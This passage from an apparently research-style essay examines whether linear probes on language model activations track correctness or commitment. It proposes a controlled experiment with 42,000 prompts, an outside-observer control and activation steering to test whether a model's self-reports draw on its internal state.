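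Tran's own experiments show the opposite problem, that the probe may not measure what its labels suggest. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept it fixed while a simulated user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one. When asked to answer again, the model repeated 81 wrong answers across 80 questions, and the score rose on 79 of those questions. The model's stated confidence tended to fall over the same turns.

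The probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer. This pattern held on new questions only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, so it may not generalize. Still, it means researchers can't assume a probe trained to detect correctness in one setting measures it in another.

A curve of report accuracy against distance requires the question, the probe and the standard for a correct report to concern the same state. If the probe measures how likely an answer is to be accurate but the report expresses the model's commitment to that answer, reports far from the hyperplane could be counted as wrong even if the model describes its commitment perfectly.

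### The missing experiment

No published study appears to plot the accuracy of self-reports against distance from a probe's hyperplane. Miao and Ungar make a similar plot, of accuracy against the projection onto a probe's direction, but they measure the accuracy of the model's answers to questions, not of its reports about itself. Rubin and colleagues varied the strength of an injection, which is the size of a disturbance rather than a distance from a boundary. Someone could plot a curve from Ji-An and colleagues' data, but the boundary would be the median of a set of sentences.

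An experiment on the running case could avoid these problems. The researcher writes 200 statements about invented people and places, so that the model has no stored facts to rely on. For each statement, she writes passages at 21 levels of support, from strongly for it to strongly against it, and words each passage in ten ways, which makes 42,000 prompts. After every statement she adds the same neutral sentence, such as "Consider this statement carefully", and records the activation at its last token. She must also replace this activation in some runs to check that it affects what the model does next.

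She then continues each prompt in separate copies. One copy tests how the model treats the statement without asking about it. For example, if the statement is that a bridge is closed, the model might have to choose a route for a driver. Another copy asks the model whether it takes the statement to be true. The recorded activation comes from the text before these questions, so it is the same in both copies. She checks the model's report against its choice of route rather than a direct true-or-false answer, which the model could match just by evaluating the statement again.

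The researcher uses half of the statements to train the probe, adjust its bias until the choices switch at a score of zero, and estimate s from ratings well away from the edge. She then writes down the curve she expects and tests it on the other half, fitting each statement and each side separately. With 200 independent reports at a given distance, she could measure an accuracy of 69% to within about 6 percentage points. Rewordings of one statement are not independent, so she would need more reports or a wider interval.

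The main control is a different model that reads the same passages, sees as many examples of the first model's choices as the first model does, and predicts the remaining choices. If its accuracy falls near the hyperplane just as the accuracy of the self-reports does, the passages there may be ambiguous. The researcher should also compare rewordings with the same level of support, since distance should still predict accuracy among them if it measures something about the model beyond the text. Asking an unrelated question, such as whether the passage mentions a date, would test whether the prompts near the hyperplane are harder in general. Training a probe on shuffled labels would show how much of the curve of accuracy against distance any direction could produce.

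| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Self-reports become less accurate near the hyperplane, by about the amount predicted from s, and stay more accurate than the outside observer | The reports draw on the state with limited precision |
| Reports and choices switch together on every statement | One computation may produce both, as if the state and the belief about it were bound together |
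| Self-reports and the outside observer become less accurate by the same amount | The passages are ambiguous, and the reports may depend only on the text |
| Accuracy does not change with distance | The probe's distance is not a margin for these reports |

A second stage would hold the text fixed and move the recorded activation along w in small steps, with unaltered runs and random pushes for comparison, much as Zou and colleagues did with their injections. If the choice of route and the report both switched near a score of zero, the report would depend on the state that guides the choice, or on something that changes with it. If only the choice switched, the model would probably be basing its report on the passage. The pushes should keep the activation within the range that the passages produce, since otherwise the model might only be reporting that something is unusual.
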